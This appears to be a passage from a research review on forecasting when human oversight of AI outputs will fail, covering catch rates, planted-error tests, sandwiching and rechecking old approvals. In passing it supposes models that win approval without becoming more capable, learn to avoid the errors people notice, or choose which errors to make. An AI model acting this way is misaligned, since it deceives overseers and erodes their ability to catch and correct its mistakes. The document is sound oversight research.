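The most obvious objection is that all the overseers in Engels and colleagues' games were AI models. No one seems to have published a version with human overseers. The method could easily include people, because it needs only a record of who beat whom.

Keeping a person's rating fixed is harder to justify, because training could raise it and loss of skill could lower it. It could also fall as better models make fewer mistakes, because people are much more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it affects trained radiologists and airport security staff. Researchers have found it hard to prevent. It persisted when they delayed people's answers and when they showed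 people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at.

In these studies, people searched images, so the effect may be weaker when people review arguments or code. If it carries over, people will miss a larger share of a better model's errors even when each error is as easy to spot as before. An experiment in which half of the outputs are wrong would then overestimate the share of errors people catch at work, where perhaps one output in 100 is wrong.

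### Whether one scale can measure AI progress

Chatbot Arena ratings are a questionable measure of general ability because they depend on which answers users prefer. A model trained to win approval may gain rating points without becoming more capable. This is a particular problem for forecasting human oversight, because the ratings partly measure how well an AI pleases the people who check it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are imperfect and suggest that this may explain some irregular results among their weaker models.

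As an alternative, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, even if no model has taken all of them. The same calculation estimates each benchmark's difficulty, which could help researchers vary the AI's ability and the task's difficulty separately. However, *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that any single index reduces varied abilities to one number. A specialised model may score low on Epoch AI's index despite being very capable in its own field.

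Researchers could forecast when unaided oversight will fail by plotting people's catch rate against the models' release dates. The slope of that plot combines how much the catch rate changes with model ability and how much ability rises each year, so they wouldn't need to measure either separately. But the forecast would be wrong if AI progress sped up or slowed down.

General ability may also be a poor predictor of skill as an overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI monitors and detected no link between their general capability and how far they fell short of the best possible performance, though a sample of nine could reveal only a strong link.

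### Why failure comes one task at a time

A single date for the failure of oversight would hide large differences between tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources. On a varied set of reasoning problems, people's majority answers were right 30% of the time and the model's answers 62%. On factual questions that required a web search, the figures were 69% and 87%. But on one test of detecting deception, people scored 83% and the model 82%. People answered these questions themselves rather than checking the model's answers, so the results show only how much the gap in ability varies across tasks.

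The average could also look reassuring after oversight had failed on the most important task. Across the eight sources in the main analysis, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. An organisation therefore needs a separate forecast for each kind of work, starting with the kinds where a missed error would do the most harm.

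For some tasks, the level at which the AI's rating plateaus matters more than how steeply it rises. If the rating levels off far below the person's, oversight of that task will never fail, however capable the AI becomes. For example, no AI can get a false factorisation past someone who multiplies the factors correctly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues suggest that researchers ask what advantage lets an evaluator win reliably, and how that advantage changes as models improve and tasks get harder. An overseer who relies on spotting clumsy reasoning, rather than on a check like multiplication, may lose the advantage within a few generations of models.

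### When nobody knows the right answer

To calculate a catch rate, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. They don't know this for work that nobody can check, so they can't measure the catch rate where oversight is most likely to fail.

The measured catch rate can rise while oversight gets worse. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the experts who supply the ground truth find 60 of them. The overseers find 45 of those 60 and none of the others, so their measured catch rate is 75% and their true rate is 45%. A later model makes 100 subtler errors. The experts find 30 of these, and the overseers find 24 of those 30 and none of the others. The measured catch rate has risen to 80%, but the true rate has fallen to 24%.

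Comparing the errors found by independent reviewers can help estimate how many they both missed. If one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 of those are the same, the second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are about 60 in total. The two reviewers found 50 between them, so about ten remain. But this method underestimates the total if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error, which is likely when a model has learned to avoid the errors that people notice.

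Researchers can also study only tasks where they know the truth and extrapolate from there. If the catch rate falls steadily on tasks that experts can still judge, that is good evidence that it will be lower on harder ones. But it can't rule out a sudden drop, for instance if people rely on a particular clue that stronger models no longer leave. Engels and colleagues' method doesn't remove this problem, because their games all had known winners.

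### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airports already measure how often screeners catch threats that almost never occur. In a system called threat image projection, the scanner sometimes adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot the fake threat immediately learn that it was a test. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training. An organisation could similarly plant errors in AI work it has already verified, and track how many its overseers catch.

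Planted errors can change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, when only one image in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when they were also given 50 practice images, with feedback after each one. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the practice images. Regular tests might therefore make overseers better at catching the types of error that are planted but do little for others, so the results would overstate how well they catch errors in general.

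The choice of planted errors also matters. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Litvak says it is unknown how well the errors planted in the psychology papers represent those in real papers. The only planted errors that every AI reviewer missed were omissions, so planted errors should include missing information as well as false statements.

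Small tests give only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* calculates that with 100 errors and 100 correct cases, a measured d′ of 1.64 has a standard error of about 0.25. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Increasing the number of correct cases to 400 narrows the range to 38–62%. The extra correct cases help because false alarms are rare, so it takes many cases to measure their rate accurately.

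### Looking for the decline before it reaches the average

The catch rate for the hardest errors is likely to fall before the average does. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant in scientific papers. Three of the better AI systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most of the errors at every level, even the blatant ones. Researchers could give human overseers a similar test with each new generation of models. A steady drop in the number of subtle errors they caught, even if they still caught the blatant ones, would be a warning that unaided oversight could fail.

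Researchers should also test overseers separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how worried to be about patients in intensive care, sometimes with an AI's prediction. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. If the AI were rarely that wrong, an average over all cases would barely show the harm.

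Sandwiching can give an earlier warning by testing checkers with less expertise, who should reach their limit while experts can still supply the right answers. Suppose laypeople catch 50% of a model's errors in some field and specialists catch 85%, which puts the specialists 301 Elo points ahead. If the AI gains 100 points a year on this task, specialists will catch only 50% of its errors in about three years. The same test could also measure the AI's rate of gain if experts checked laypeople's verdicts on several generations of models.

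Using laypeople's results to predict when specialists will fail assumes that specialists will fail in the same way, only later, which may be wrong. Laypeople may rely on how confident a report sounds, while specialists test its claims against what they know. Researchers could check for such a difference while both groups can still do the task. Laypeople's results are a reasonable guide to specialists' future results if each new model lowers both groups' ratings by about the same amount, but not if only the laypeople get worse.

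### Going back to old verdicts

Organisations can also record what people approved and recheck it when better evidence appears. Better checking tools made this possible for some mathematical work in 2026. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people had translated into formal statements by hand and then reviewed. Later AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another seven theorems, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. This matters because checking the formal statement is the part of proof checking that people still have to do.

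According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, an AI proof-checking system called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 preprints of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, which outside experts confirmed. The main conclusions survived, so the review failed if it was meant to ensure that every proof was correct, but not if it was meant to ensure only that the main results were true.

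The later verdict may also be wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) concludes that human reviewers' judgements must stay open to inspection and revision. Timing can also distort the comparison between models, because people have had longer to find an older model's mistakes. A fairer measure would be the share of approvals that people overturn within, say, six months of each model's release.

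### Leaving enough time to respond

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to act on it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, probably the closest alternative to Engels and colleagues' approach to appear in 2026, accounts for the time that new training takes to work. It sets a catch rate that people must be able to sustain without their usual automated checker until the training takes effect, rather than predicting failure from the AI's general ability. If people lose 10% of their checking capability each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start with about 37% more capability than the minimum.

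The paper suggests adapting US rules for nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and every operator takes an annual test. For AI oversight, the equivalent would be a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests with known errors, and supervised work for people who fall behind. The paper's framework doesn't cover errors humans can't evaluate, or an AI that chooses which errors to make.

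The same allowance for delay can apply to AI progress. Suppose an organisation needs its overseers to catch 90% of errors and would take a year to introduce another form of oversight. If the AI gains 100 points a year in the task, the organisation has to act when the catch rate falls to 94%, because a year later it will be 90%. If the AI gains 200 points a year, it has to act at 97%. It takes about 300 known errors to tell 94% from 90% with reasonable confidence, and a similar number to tell 97% from 94%.
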